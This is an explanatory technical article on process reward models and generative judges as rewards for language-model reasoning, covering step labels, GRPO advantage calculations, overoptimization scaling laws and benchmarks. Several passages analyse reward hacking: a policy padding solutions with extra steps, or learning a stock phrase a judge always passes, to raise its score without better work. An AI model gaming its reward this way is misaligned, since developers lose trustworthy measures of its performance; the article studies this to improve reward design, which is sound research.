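# Process reward models and generative judges as rewards for intermediate reasoning in reinforcement learning

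## How a reasoning step gets its reward

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a scorer gives the attempt a number (the reward), and the training algorithm shifts the system towards whatever earned high rewards. When a language model is trained to reason, the attempt is a written solution, and the model being trained is called the policy. A trajectory is everything the policy produces on one task, including its reasoning steps, any calls to outside tools, and the answer. A rollout is one trajectory sampled from the policy during training.

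The simplest reward is an answer check, also called a verifiable reward or an outcome reward, which is a rule that compares the final answer with a known one and returns 1 or 0. It takes almost no compute, but it works only when the answer is known, and it gives a single number for a text that may be very long. Two other kinds of scorer can also evaluate the intermediate steps. A process reward model (PRM) is a learned model that returns a number for each reasoning step without generating text. A generative judge is a language model that writes its verdict as text, usually after some written reasoning. As training signals, they differ in accuracy, noise, compute and how easily a policy can exploit them, and much of that difference comes from how each one produces its number.

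### A wrong step under a right answer

Take a problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. A man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use in two days? Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, printed one model's solution as a deliberately bad specimen. It comes down to three steps:

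1. Three outings at two masks each make 6 masks a day.
2. Each day he "goes out 6 face masks". A day has two days in it, which makes 6 × 2 = 12.
3. The final answer is 12.

The final answer is right, but the second step is nonsense. An answer check compares the solution's 12 with the reference answer of 12 and returns 1, so the solution is a false positive, meaning a wrong step or solution that the scorer accepts.

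A PRM returns three numbers for the same text, perhaps 0.97, 0.15 and 0.20 (invented figures). The drop at step 2 shows where the error is, and the number at step 3 stays low if the PRM's builders trained it to score whether everything so far is correct. The PRM doesn't explain its scores. A generative judge would write a few sentences explaining that step 1 multiplies correctly, but step 2 relies on a false statement about days, so the reasoning is incorrect even though step 2's product happens to be the one the problem needs. A short program then extracts the verdict and converts it to a number, because the training algorithm can use only a number.

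Neither result is guaranteed. A lenient judge could treat the problem in step 2 as clumsy wording and pass the step, and some PRMs would score it near 1 because of the labels they were trained on.

### Inside a process reward model

A language model normally ends in a layer, the head, that turns its internal state into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) replaced the head of maths models from Alibaba's Qwen series, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, with two small layers that output a single number. They split solutions into steps at blank lines and used the number at the last token of each step as its score. Because the model reads from left to right, a step's score depends only on the problem and the solution up to the end of that step. The model scores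 all the steps in one pass over the solution.

Training needs a label $y_i$ for each step, 1 for good and 0 for bad. If $r_i$ is the model's score for step $i$ of $K$ steps, the usual loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[\,y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\,\big],$$

which grows steeply when the model is confident and wrong. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a textbook chapter, gives the code: a mask removes every token from the loss except the one that closes each step.

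The new head is optional. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) kept the ordinary head and trained the model to predict a label token after each step. They used the probability of the "positive" token as the score, so each step still gets a single number with no written explanation. To rank whole solutions, they multiplied the step scores, which gives about 0.03 for the invented figures above. Other teams use the lowest score, here 0.15. Reinforcement learning doesn't require combining the scores, because each step can receive its own reward.

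### Human labels

The first labels for reasoning steps came from people. Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to find the first major mistake. A step was a major mistake if it stated something false or had to be undone to reach the right answer. Every step before the mistake got the label "correct", and the rest got "incorrect". After cleaning the data, the team had 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

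The mask solution came from a policy trained only on answer checks, starting from a model prompted with five worked examples. Even after a reward model had picked the best of 96 samples per problem, 12.4% of that policy's right answers contained at least one wrong step. Training against a learned reward model instead of the check reduced this figure to 5.5%, while the share of wrong final answers fell much less, from 16.6% to 13.8%. The step-error figures are rough, and the 12.4% could be anywhere from 2.1% to 22.8%, depending on whether both annotators or only one had to mark a step wrong.

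The reward model behind that improvement was an outcome reward model (ORM), which predicts whether the final answer will be right. It was trained without step labels, yet its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognizing a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warned that this might not hold outside maths, because bad steps in maths seldom lead to good answers.

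At OpenAI, Lightman and colleagues repeated this on a much larger scale, collecting about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to competition problems from MATH, a harder dataset. They released the labels as PRM800K, which many later PRMs have used. Labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative and, for most of the project, stopped at the first negative. The team mostly showed them solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in them. Using the finished PRM to choose among many sampled solutions solved 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. The team deliberately did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions, so this result is evidence about PRMs as selectors and leaves open how they behave as rewards.

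### Monte Carlo labels, and what they measure

Human labels are expensive, and a few months later a method appeared that did without them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". To estimate it, they cut a solution off after the step, had a second model (the completer) finish it eight times, and checked the eight answers. The soft label is the fraction that came out right. The hard label is 1 if any of them did:

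$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{\text{right answers}}{N}, \qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if at least one of the } N \text{ answers is right}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

They then used the PRM to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm, giving a reward at the end of each step. Accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With an outcome reward model in the same setup, accuracy reached 81.8% and 31.3%, so rewarding the steps added about two percentage points on each benchmark.

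In the mask solution, the text already contains the number 12 after step 2, so nearly every completion will end in 12, and this method gives the nonsensical step a hard label of 1 and a soft label close to 1. An annotator following the DeepMind instructions would label it 0. It is just as easy to construct the opposite mistake, where a sound step gets a 0 because it leads to a route too hard for the completer. Chance also affects the hard label. If one completion in ten succeeds from some step, the probability that at least one of eight does is $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%, so the step will probably be labeled "good" even though most completions from it fail.

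Zhang, Zheng and colleagues argue that Monte Carlo labels train a PRM to predict whether a step makes success likely, while its users expect it to judge whether the step is correct. In reinforcement learning, a model that estimates future success is called a value model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, dividing PRMs into value-based and correctness-based ones.

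Correctness alone may not be the right thing to reward, since a step that restates the problem is correct but makes no progress. The human labels allow for this. Lightman's labelling instructions reserved "positive" for steps that were correct and also made progress, and the DeepMind definition of a major mistake includes steps that are not false but still ruin the solution. Some teams build progress directly into the Monte Carlo label. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) divides the success rate after a step by the rate just before it, and calls the step good if the ratio clears a threshold. With eight completions, a threshold of 0.9 passes any step that does not lower the success rate, while a threshold of 1.1 requires the step to raise it. When the team checked 450 of its step labels by hand, it corrected 46.

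### Labels written by another model

The third source is a capable language model that labels each step right or wrong. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to label 860,000 solutions that they had also labelled by Monte Carlo. They trained a PRM on each set of labels and tested both on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none. The score, F1, balances success on solutions with errors against success on those without errors. The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels scored 40.1, and the one trained on model-written labels scored 46.5. A PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels, which cover 264,000 samples, scored 56.5. The team also tried keeping only the solutions where the Monte Carlo labels and the model located the error at the same step. This left about 40% of the solutions, and a PRM trained on them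 did about as well as one trained on all the model-written labels.

Model-written labels are more reliable for some kinds of step than for others. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM for question answering with a search tool, using labels from the reasoning model QwQ-32B. In a human audit of 50 trajectories, people agreed with 84% of the labels. A second audit, by a stronger model, measured agreement for each step type using kappa, a statistic where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for search steps, and 0.12 for plain reasoning steps. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of that audit, but their near-chance agreement is the most important result for anyone who wants to reward intermediate reasoning.

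In mathematics, a proof checker can replace the labelling model. *LeanPRM* (2026) pairs each step with a line in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can check, and labels the step by whether the line passes. This removes opinion from the label but adds translation errors. Of 30 audited steps that had failed because the Lean line misapplied a theorem, 26 were mathematically sound, and the project dropped that class of steps from its data. People also still have to decide what counts as an error. LeanPRM's labels mark the first *unjustified* step, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution.

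### How a generative judge reaches a verdict

The quickest way to get a generative judge is to write a prompt for a language model. Lambert reproduces an influential prompt for comparing two chatbot answers. Its instructions are to be impartial, give a brief explanation, ignore the order and length of the answers, and end with a verdict in a fixed format that a program can find. A prompt for judging reasoning works the same way, with the problem and the numbered steps in place of the two answers. Depending on the prompt, the judge gives one verdict on the whole trajectory or one per step.

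The alternative is to train a model for judging. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, began with a bare version: they fine-tuned a language model to answer "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and took the probability of "Yes" as the score. Their fuller version first writes a check of the solution, line by line, and then answers the question. Since two written checks of one solution can disagree, they sampled $K$ of them (usually 32) and averaged:

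$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p\big(\text{Yes} \mid x,\, y,\, v_k\big),$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y$ the solution and $v_k$ the $k$-th written check. A PRM has no equivalent of this. Running it twice on the same text gives the same number, so extra computation buys nothing.

Training this version required examples of good checks, which another language model wrote. Keeping every check with a correct final verdict was too weak a filter, because a random guess is right half the time. The writing model therefore also received a reference solution, which makes errors easier to point out. The verifier's training data left that reference out.

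In the main example, a solution overlooks the word "each" in a problem about streaming subscriptions and prices two services as one. A conventional scorer that outputs only a number gave it 0.999. The written check identified the missing word, and the averaged score was 0.0015. In a second example, a solution to a harder problem contains an algebra error. The number-only scorer gave it 0.827, while the written checks averaged 0.438, which is correctly below 0.5 but only slightly. Across the whole GSM8K test, using the trained verifier to pick the best of several solutions raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%.

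A judge can write at length about the reasoning and still give an outcome score. This verifier goes through the steps, but the final question it answers is "Is the answer correct?" For the mask solution, the correct reply is "Yes", regardless of the reasoning.

### Three separate choices

A developer can make three choices about a scorer independently: whether it returns only a number or writes text first, whether it is trained for the job or only prompted, and whether it scores each step or the whole trajectory. Researchers tend to treat these as a single choice between PRMs and judges.

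| Scorer | Output | Trained or prompted | Unit scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM of Lightman and colleagues | number | trained on human step labels | step |
| Outcome reward model of Lightman and colleagues | number | trained on final-answer checks | whole solution |
| Verifier of Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues | text, then a number | trained on written checks | whole solution |
| Qwen model that wrote labels for Zhang, Zheng and colleagues | text | prompted | step |

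Generative PRMs write a critique of a step and then derive a score from it, according to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). In the terms used above, they are generative judges trained on step labels. The name is best kept for those, though Liu and colleagues also apply it to judges that are only prompted. Their trained examples include ThinkPRM, fine-tuned on long written verifications; GenPRM, which also writes and runs code to check a step; R-PRM, which learns from a stronger model's judgments; and StepWiser, trained by reinforcement learning. StepWiser writes out its judgments, but its training labels come from Monte Carlo rollouts and reflect the change in success rate across a chunk of reasoning, so they measure value. Readers therefore can't tell from the form of the output whether a score means that a step is correct or that it is likely to succeed.

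### From scores to an update

Much of the recent work feeds these scores into group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of $G$ rollouts for one problem, each rollout $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm computes

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The advantage estimates how much better a rollout is than its baseline, measured here in units of the group's standard deviation. Training makes every token in the rollout more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, and larger advantages cause larger changes. To limit how much the policy changes, a clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability far in one update, and a penalty grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy. PPO estimates the baseline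 with a second network about as large as the policy, which GRPO avoids by using the group average.

If all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which bases its rewards on answer checks, therefore keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong rollout.

*DeepSeekMath* normalizes step scores by pooling them across all rollouts in the group, subtracting the pool's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores of its own step and all later steps in the same rollout. Here are four invented rollouts of the mask problem. B is the solution with two days in a day, and the step scores follow the DeepMind rule that every step from the first mistake onwards is wrong.

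| Rollout | Answer check | Advantage of every token | Step scores | Advantages in steps 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 6 a day; two days, so 12; answer 12 | 1 | +1 | 1, 1, 1 | +3, +2, +1 |
| B: 6 a day; "2 days in a day", so 12; answer 12 | 1 | +1 | 1, 0, 0 | −1, −2, −1 |
| C: 6 a day; two days, so 12; doubles again, answer 24 | 0 | −1 | 1, 1, 0 | +1, 0, −1 |
| D: 2 + 3 = 5 a day; two days, so 10; answer 10 | 0 | −1 | 0, 0, 0 | −3, −2, −1 |

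The four answer checks and the twelve step scores both have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. Under the answer check, A and B get the same advantage, so training reinforces the nonsense in B as strongly as the sound reasoning in A. A judge that scores whole trajectories and rejects B changes the rewards to 1, 0, 0, 0. A's advantage becomes +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each, so training now discourages all of B, including its correct first step.

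With step scores, B's most negative advantage is at step 2, where the fault is. But the same first step, "6 a day", receives +3 in A, −1 in B and +1 in C, because each figure also includes the scores of all later steps. The step's net advantage is positive only across the group. Summing also makes the number of steps matter. If A had spread the same reasoning over six good steps instead of three, its first step would have had an advantage of +4.9. A policy can learn to add steps in this way to raise its score without doing the task better, which is reward hacking.

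The labels matter as much as the formula. Suppose the PRM had learned from Monte Carlo labels, so that all three steps of B score 1, and suppose no completion recovers from D's opening error. Then A and B both receive +2.1, +1.4 and +0.7. The step-by-step reward repeats the answer check's false positive and uses far more compute.

These calculations also assume that the scorer's accuracy is fixed, but it changes during training. With every update, the policy's writing changes and moves away from the solutions used to train or test the scorer. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that this distribution shift forces a reward model to extrapolate to texts unlike any it has seen. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) addressed the problem in one variant of its training by continuing to train the reward model on the policy's new rollouts, mixed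 with 10% of older data.

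## What theory predicts when a policy learns from an imperfect score

A PRM that scores steps well at first can become a poor reward later in the same training run, even though the PRM itself has not changed. Algebra separates two causes of this decline, one of which affects only scorers that predict success.

### Why a fixed PRM goes out of date

Let $c$ stand for a problem together with the steps written so far, and let $q^{\pi}(c)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$, continuing from there, reaches the right answer. Monte Carlo labels estimate this probability. Suppose a PRM learned its scores $r(c)$ from completions by a policy $\pi_1$ and now has to score the work of another policy, $\pi_2$. Adding and subtracting $q^{\pi_1}(c)$ gives

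$$r(c) - q^{\pi_2}(c) = \underbrace{r(c) - q^{\pi_1}(c)}_{\text{scoring error}} + \underbrace{q^{\pi_1}(c) - q^{\pi_2}(c)}_{\text{policy gap}}.$$

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) introduced this decomposition in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* to explain why PRM scores are misleading when used to choose among sampled solutions. In their setting, $\pi_1$ is often a strong model and $\pi_2$ a weaker one, so the scores are too high. They measured such a bias with a 2-billion-parameter model as $\pi_2$. In reinforcement learning, $\pi_1$ may be the policy at the start of the run and $\pi_2$ the same policy many updates later. If training works, $\pi_2$ succeeds more often than $\pi_1$, so the scores are too low.

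Scores that are too low by the same amount everywhere do no harm in GRPO, because it subtracts the average. Outdated scores do harm when the policy has improved more on some routes than on others. Suppose $\pi_1$ solves a problem 60% of the time if it begins by listing cases and 20% of the time if it begins by setting up an equation. Training improves its algebra, and the new policy $\pi_2$ succeeds 70% of the time with cases and 90% with an equation. A PRM that estimates $\pi_1$'s success rates exactly still returns 0.6 and 0.2. It therefore still favors listing cases, which is now the worse opening, and more labels from $\pi_1$ would not correct this ranking.

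The policy gap exists because the label is defined in terms of a policy. A correctness label doesn't depend on one. For example, the claim that a day has two days in it is false whichever policy writes the next line, so if a fixed truth value replaces both $q$ terms, the gap is zero. Scorers trained only on final answers do have a policy gap. *AutoPSV* (2024) proves that such a scorer, when optimally fitted, estimates the likelihood of eventually reaching the correct answer from a partial solution. Whether a generative judge has a policy gap depends on what it is asked and how it was trained. A judge prompted to look for false statements has no gap, while StepWiser, which learned from rollouts, does.

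Scoring error is a risk for all of them as the policy's writing changes. Pan and colleagues point out that the number of possible texts is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the length, so even a small rewording produces a text that was probably not in the scorer's training data. Qiao and colleagues isolated scoring error by keeping the completion policy the same, which makes the policy gap zero. Their PRM, built on an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model, made errors centred on zero for familiar kinds of problem and much larger errors on a geometry collection left out of its training. Because they changed the problems rather than the policy, the result is only indirect evidence about drift during a run. Still, it shows why correctness labels are not a complete solution, since the scorer may become less accurate on unfamiliar text even though what counts as a correct step stays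 the same.

### How far a policy can follow an imperfect score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, from OpenAI, is the best-known measurement of the damage done by optimizing an imperfect reward. To avoid the expense of human ratings, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "true" reward. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its choices between pairs of responses. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with PPO against a proxy and tracked the true reward as well.

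They measured how far the policy had moved by the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the log of the ratio between the new and the old probability. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gain in true reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each proxy. The derivative is $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$. Setting it to zero puts the peak at

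$$d^{*} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^{*}) = \beta d^{*}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$ (invented values), the gain in true reward is 1.45 at $d = 2$ and peaks at 1.79 when $d = 4.5$, a KL divergence of about 20. It falls to 1.35 by $d = 8$ and to zero at $d = 12.2$. The proxy score keeps climbing, roughly in proportion to $d$ in Gao's runs, so a developer who watches only that score cannot tell that the true reward has peaked.

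Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and almost the same $\alpha$. In the example, lowering $\beta$ to 0.3 moves the peak out to $d = 10.3$ and raises it to 3.1, so a modest gain in robustness lets the policy move much further before the true reward starts to fall. A penalty on KL divergence kept the policy from drifting as far but did not improve the true reward at any given distance, so it acted as a form of early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

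They also used the formula to predict the effect of retraining the reward model during training. If each of $k$ fresh models covers an equal share of the distance, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, the final reward rises by $\beta d \log k$. One retraining halfway to $d = 8$ would raise the 1.35 above to 3.57. This is an extrapolation from the curve, and they did not test it experimentally.

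This 2022 result concerns reward models that score whole responses, and two later studies support its general shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true reward. Gao's formula also fit these data, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well as Gao's formula, so the evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for the logarithm.

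Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the attainable gain depends on the data used to train the reward model. In a simplified model with $M$ pairwise comparisons and a limit $K$ on the KL divergence, they proved that the gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$. When data is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising $M$ to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. Their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter model as the ground truth, closely followed the predicted dependence on $M$. However, they selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy and did not train one. Neither study fitted a curve to step rewards or to a generative judge. The curve gives reason to expect a peak with those rewards, but its constants for them are unknown.

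### One mistake in a group of eight

Gao's curve averages over many updates. Within a single update, GRPO's normalization can make one wrong verdict very influential. Suppose the policy writes eight solutions to a hard problem, all equally wrong, and a judge gives one of them 1 and the others 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.331, so the mistaken solution receives

$$\hat{A} = \frac{1 - 0.125}{0.331} \approx 2.65,$$

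and the other seven receive −0.38 each. (With the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight, the figure is 2.47.) An answer check would have given eight zeros and no update. With the judge, the policy gets a strong push towards one arbitrary wrong solution.

If one solution in a group of $G$ outscores the others, which all tie, its advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$. This grows with group size, from 3.9 with 16 rollouts to 7.9 with 64. The size of the judge's mistake makes no difference. If the judge gives seven solutions 0.50 and a wrong eighth one 0.51, the eighth's advantage is still 2.65, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the gap. The same mistake has less effect on an easier problem. If four of the eight solutions are right and the judge passes those four and one wrong one, the wrong one's advantage is only 0.77. False positives are therefore reinforced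 most strongly on problems that the policy can't yet solve.

The effect of a judge's mistakes depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose a judge passes 10% of wrong solutions and rejects 10% of right ones at random. If a share $p$ of the rollouts is right, the average reward is $0.1 + 0.8p$, which still rises with $p$, so the same policy remains best. In a group of eight wrong solutions, the judge passes at least one 57% of the time, but each is equally likely to pass, so the effects of these errors on the policy cancel out over many groups. Training is noisier, however, and needs more rollouts.

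A judge might be right about everything except solutions that end with "I have checked this by substitution", which it always passes. If only one rollout in fifty ends that way at first, the judge is at least 98% accurate on rollouts from the initial policy. But whenever such a rollout appears in a group whose other rollouts are all wrong, it gets the +2.65 advantage, and each of these updates makes the sentence more likely. The advantage falls to 1 when half the group ends with the sentence and to 0 when the whole group does. The updates stop once the policy always writes the sentence and the judge always returns 1.

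Gao and colleagues draw the same line in their account of the curve. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the true reward is normally distributed too, then each extra point of proxy reward brings on average

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of true reward. With equal variances that is half a point. The fraction is never negative, so noise of this kind can flatten the curve but can't turn it downwards. They put the downturn down mainly to patterns that hold in the training data and fail outside it, such as a link between longer answers and better ones. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, add a reason why policies end up in such places: a scorer that squeezes many qualities into one number may give a valid proof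 and a fabricated argument the same score, and the fabrication is easier to produce.

A generative judge allows averaging over several sampled verdicts, which a PRM does not. Averaging reduces only the random part of the error, and the size of that part in practice has to be measured. It does not remove the error caused by a phrase that misleads the judge in every sample.

### An accurate scorer can still teach slowly

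Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the most accurate scorer is not necessarily the best one to train against. They define accuracy as the share of output pairs that a reward model puts in the right order. This measure ignores how far apart the scores are, and the policy learns from the distance between them.

Suppose a policy writes answer B half the time, answer C half the time, and the excellent answer A almost never. From best to worst, the true order is A, B, C. One scorer gives 1 to A, 0.01 to B and 0 to C. It ranks every pair correctly, but the two answers the policy usually writes get nearly the same score, so the variance of the reward is about 0.000025. Another scorer gives 1 to B and 0 to both A and C. It scores A incorrectly, but its variance is 0.25, and it moves the policy from C to B much sooner.

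They first prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power $-1/3$, so a variance 10,000 times smaller raises this minimum about 22-fold. They also prove that a policy can learn arbitrarily more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model than from one that ranks almost every pair of outputs wrongly. Both proofs assume exact gradients, and the second also assumes a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each possible output. Experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory. Training on a proxy sometimes worked better than training on the true reward, because the proxy's scores were more spread out.

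GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which stretches small differences in score to the same scale as large ones. This would remedy small differences if the scorer had no noise. With a noisy scorer, it stretches the noise by the same factor, as with the 0.51 above, so small differences are useful only if they are reliable.

Razin and colleagues also proved that a reward model can separate the outputs of one policy well and those of another hardly at all. A reward model that separated early rollouts well may therefore give almost equal scores to later ones, even if its accuracy hasn't dropped. The same reasoning supports rewarding steps, because when every answer in a group is wrong, the answer check has zero variance, but step scores can still differ between a solution that failed at the last line and one that failed at the first.

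### Whether step rewards are statistically easier to learn from

The usual argument for step rewards is that a single number at the end of a long solution leaves the policy to guess which step earned it. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, questioned how much is lost. They considered a fixed dataset of $n$ trajectories, each with $H$ steps and a label that gives only the total reward. Their method fits a reward for each step so that the sums match the totals, and then trains on the fitted step rewards. For any policy $\pi$, the error in its estimated value is, up to a constant, at most

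$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure, and $C$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ and the data-collecting policy take a given action in a given state. Algorithms that see every step reward depend on $C$ in the same way. Outcome labels are then no harder to learn from, apart from factors that grow as a power of $H$.

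This is surprising, because a fitted reward could match the total while being far too high on one step and far too low on the next. The proof uses states that many trajectories share. If different beginnings lead to the same state and different endings follow it, errors before and after that state can't cancel in every combination, so the fitted reward has to be nearly right on each part.

A language model that writes token by token has no such shared states. Its state is the whole text so far, so two texts that differ at one token can never reach the same state again. As Jia and colleagues note, $C$ then becomes essentially a ratio between the probabilities of whole trajectories. A policy that doubles the probability of each of 20 choices has a ratio of $2^{20}$, about a million. This coefficient applies to both step and outcome supervision, and the theorem no longer shows that a small number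 of outcome labels is enough. The theorem removes a general argument for step rewards, but it does not settle whether written reasoning needs them.

The theorem does not cover every kind of outcome. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) shows that even when the outcome is a sum of step rewards, replacing them with one label adds a factor of $H$ that no algorithm can avoid. If the outcome is 1 only when every step succeeds, the worst case may need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories. A long proof is closer to this case than to a sum, because one bad line can ruin it. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that collects its own trajectories, which is closer to how policies train on rollouts. Outcome rewards suffice there under conditions on how varied the reachable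 states are. But the paper also constructs a two-step problem where the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of unknowns in the reward. When the learner sees each step's reward, it grows only as roughly the square of that number. These are worst-case results, and nobody has shown that mathematical reasoning is such a case.

### Step rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

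Extra rewards can speed up learning, but they can also change what the policy learns to do. Suppose a PRM estimates the probability of success, which starts at 0.5 for some problem. A right solution takes three steps, which score 0.6, 0.9 and 1. A wrong solution has four steps that score 0.8 each, then a last step that scores 0. If the reward for each step is its score, the total is 2.5 for the right solution and 3.2 for the wrong one. If the reward is instead the *change* in the score at each step, the totals are +0.5 and −0.5.

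Jia and colleagues proved that if each step is rewarded with the probability of success after it (its Q-value), the policy that maximizes this reward can fall short of the true best policy by at least a third of the reward scale. They also proved that rewarding each step with the change in that probability (its advantage) keeps the true best policy optimal, whichever fixed policy the probabilities refer to.

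The advantage result is closely related to potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the text so far, called the potential, and add to the ordinary reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the algorithm discounts later rewards. The potential must be zero once the solution is finished. With $\gamma = 1$, every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the additions sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the bare problem. All solutions to a problem shift by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

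The potential doesn't have to be accurate. A frozen PRM could serve as $\Phi$ despite its scoring error and policy gap, and the best policy under the answer check would remain the best. The guarantee covers only which policy is optimal, so a bad potential can still slow learning or steer a finite run toward worse policies.

Ordinary step scores break the condition because they don't cancel when summed, so the total depends on the route and, as in the mask example, on the number of steps. Some teams take the minimum instead of the sum, which removes the incentive to add steps but still doesn't meet the condition. The pooled normalization in *DeepSeekMath* would make even a proper shaping reward break the condition. It subtracts the pool's mean $m$ from every step's reward, so a solution with $n$ steps loses $nm$ in total, and the total again depends on length.

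The answer check gives the mask solution with "two days in a day" the same reward as the sound one, and the guarantee of potential-based shaping means they stay tied. A developer who wants the policy to prefer sound reasoning has to use a reward that can change which policy is best, and the scorer's mistakes can then change that as well.

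## Tests on fixed data and how well they predict training results

A scorer's mistakes can change what a policy learns, so developers try to measure those mistakes before training starts. They usually run the scorer on a fixed set of solutions whose errors people have already located. Papers on PRMs and judges cite ProcessBench and PRMBench most often.

### How the two benchmarks work

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics marked the first wrong step in each solution, or recorded that there was none. The team kept a solution only if three of at most five annotators agreed, which removed about 30% of the candidates, probably including many of the most debatable ones.

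In one example, the problem is to find an angle $n$ between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then uses $\cos\theta = \cos(180^\circ - \theta)$, which has the wrong sign and gives 28° instead of 152°. A scorer has to name the step with this error. Later steps don't count, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a valid deduction from a false premise is correct.

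The annotations also show how often a check of the final answer accepts bad reasoning. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% had at least one wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. These solutions were written by models dating from 2024 or earlier, so current rates may differ, but the share with a wrong step rose with difficulty for every model in the set.

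Let $a$ be the share of flawed solutions in which the scorer names exactly the right step, and $b$ the share of sound solutions that it passes. The benchmark's score is their harmonic mean,

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b},$$

which stays low if either share is low. A scorer that accepts everything has $b = 100\%$ and $a = 0$, so its F1 is 0. The results that Bao, Ip and colleagues (2026) list in *SPRM* include a less extreme case. On OlympiadBench, a prompted Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct passed 97.3% of the sound solutions but located only 19.5% of the errors. The plain average is 58.4, and the F1 is 32.5. GPT-4o, with 58.4% and 45.8%, has a lower plain average (52.1) but a much higher F1 (51.4).

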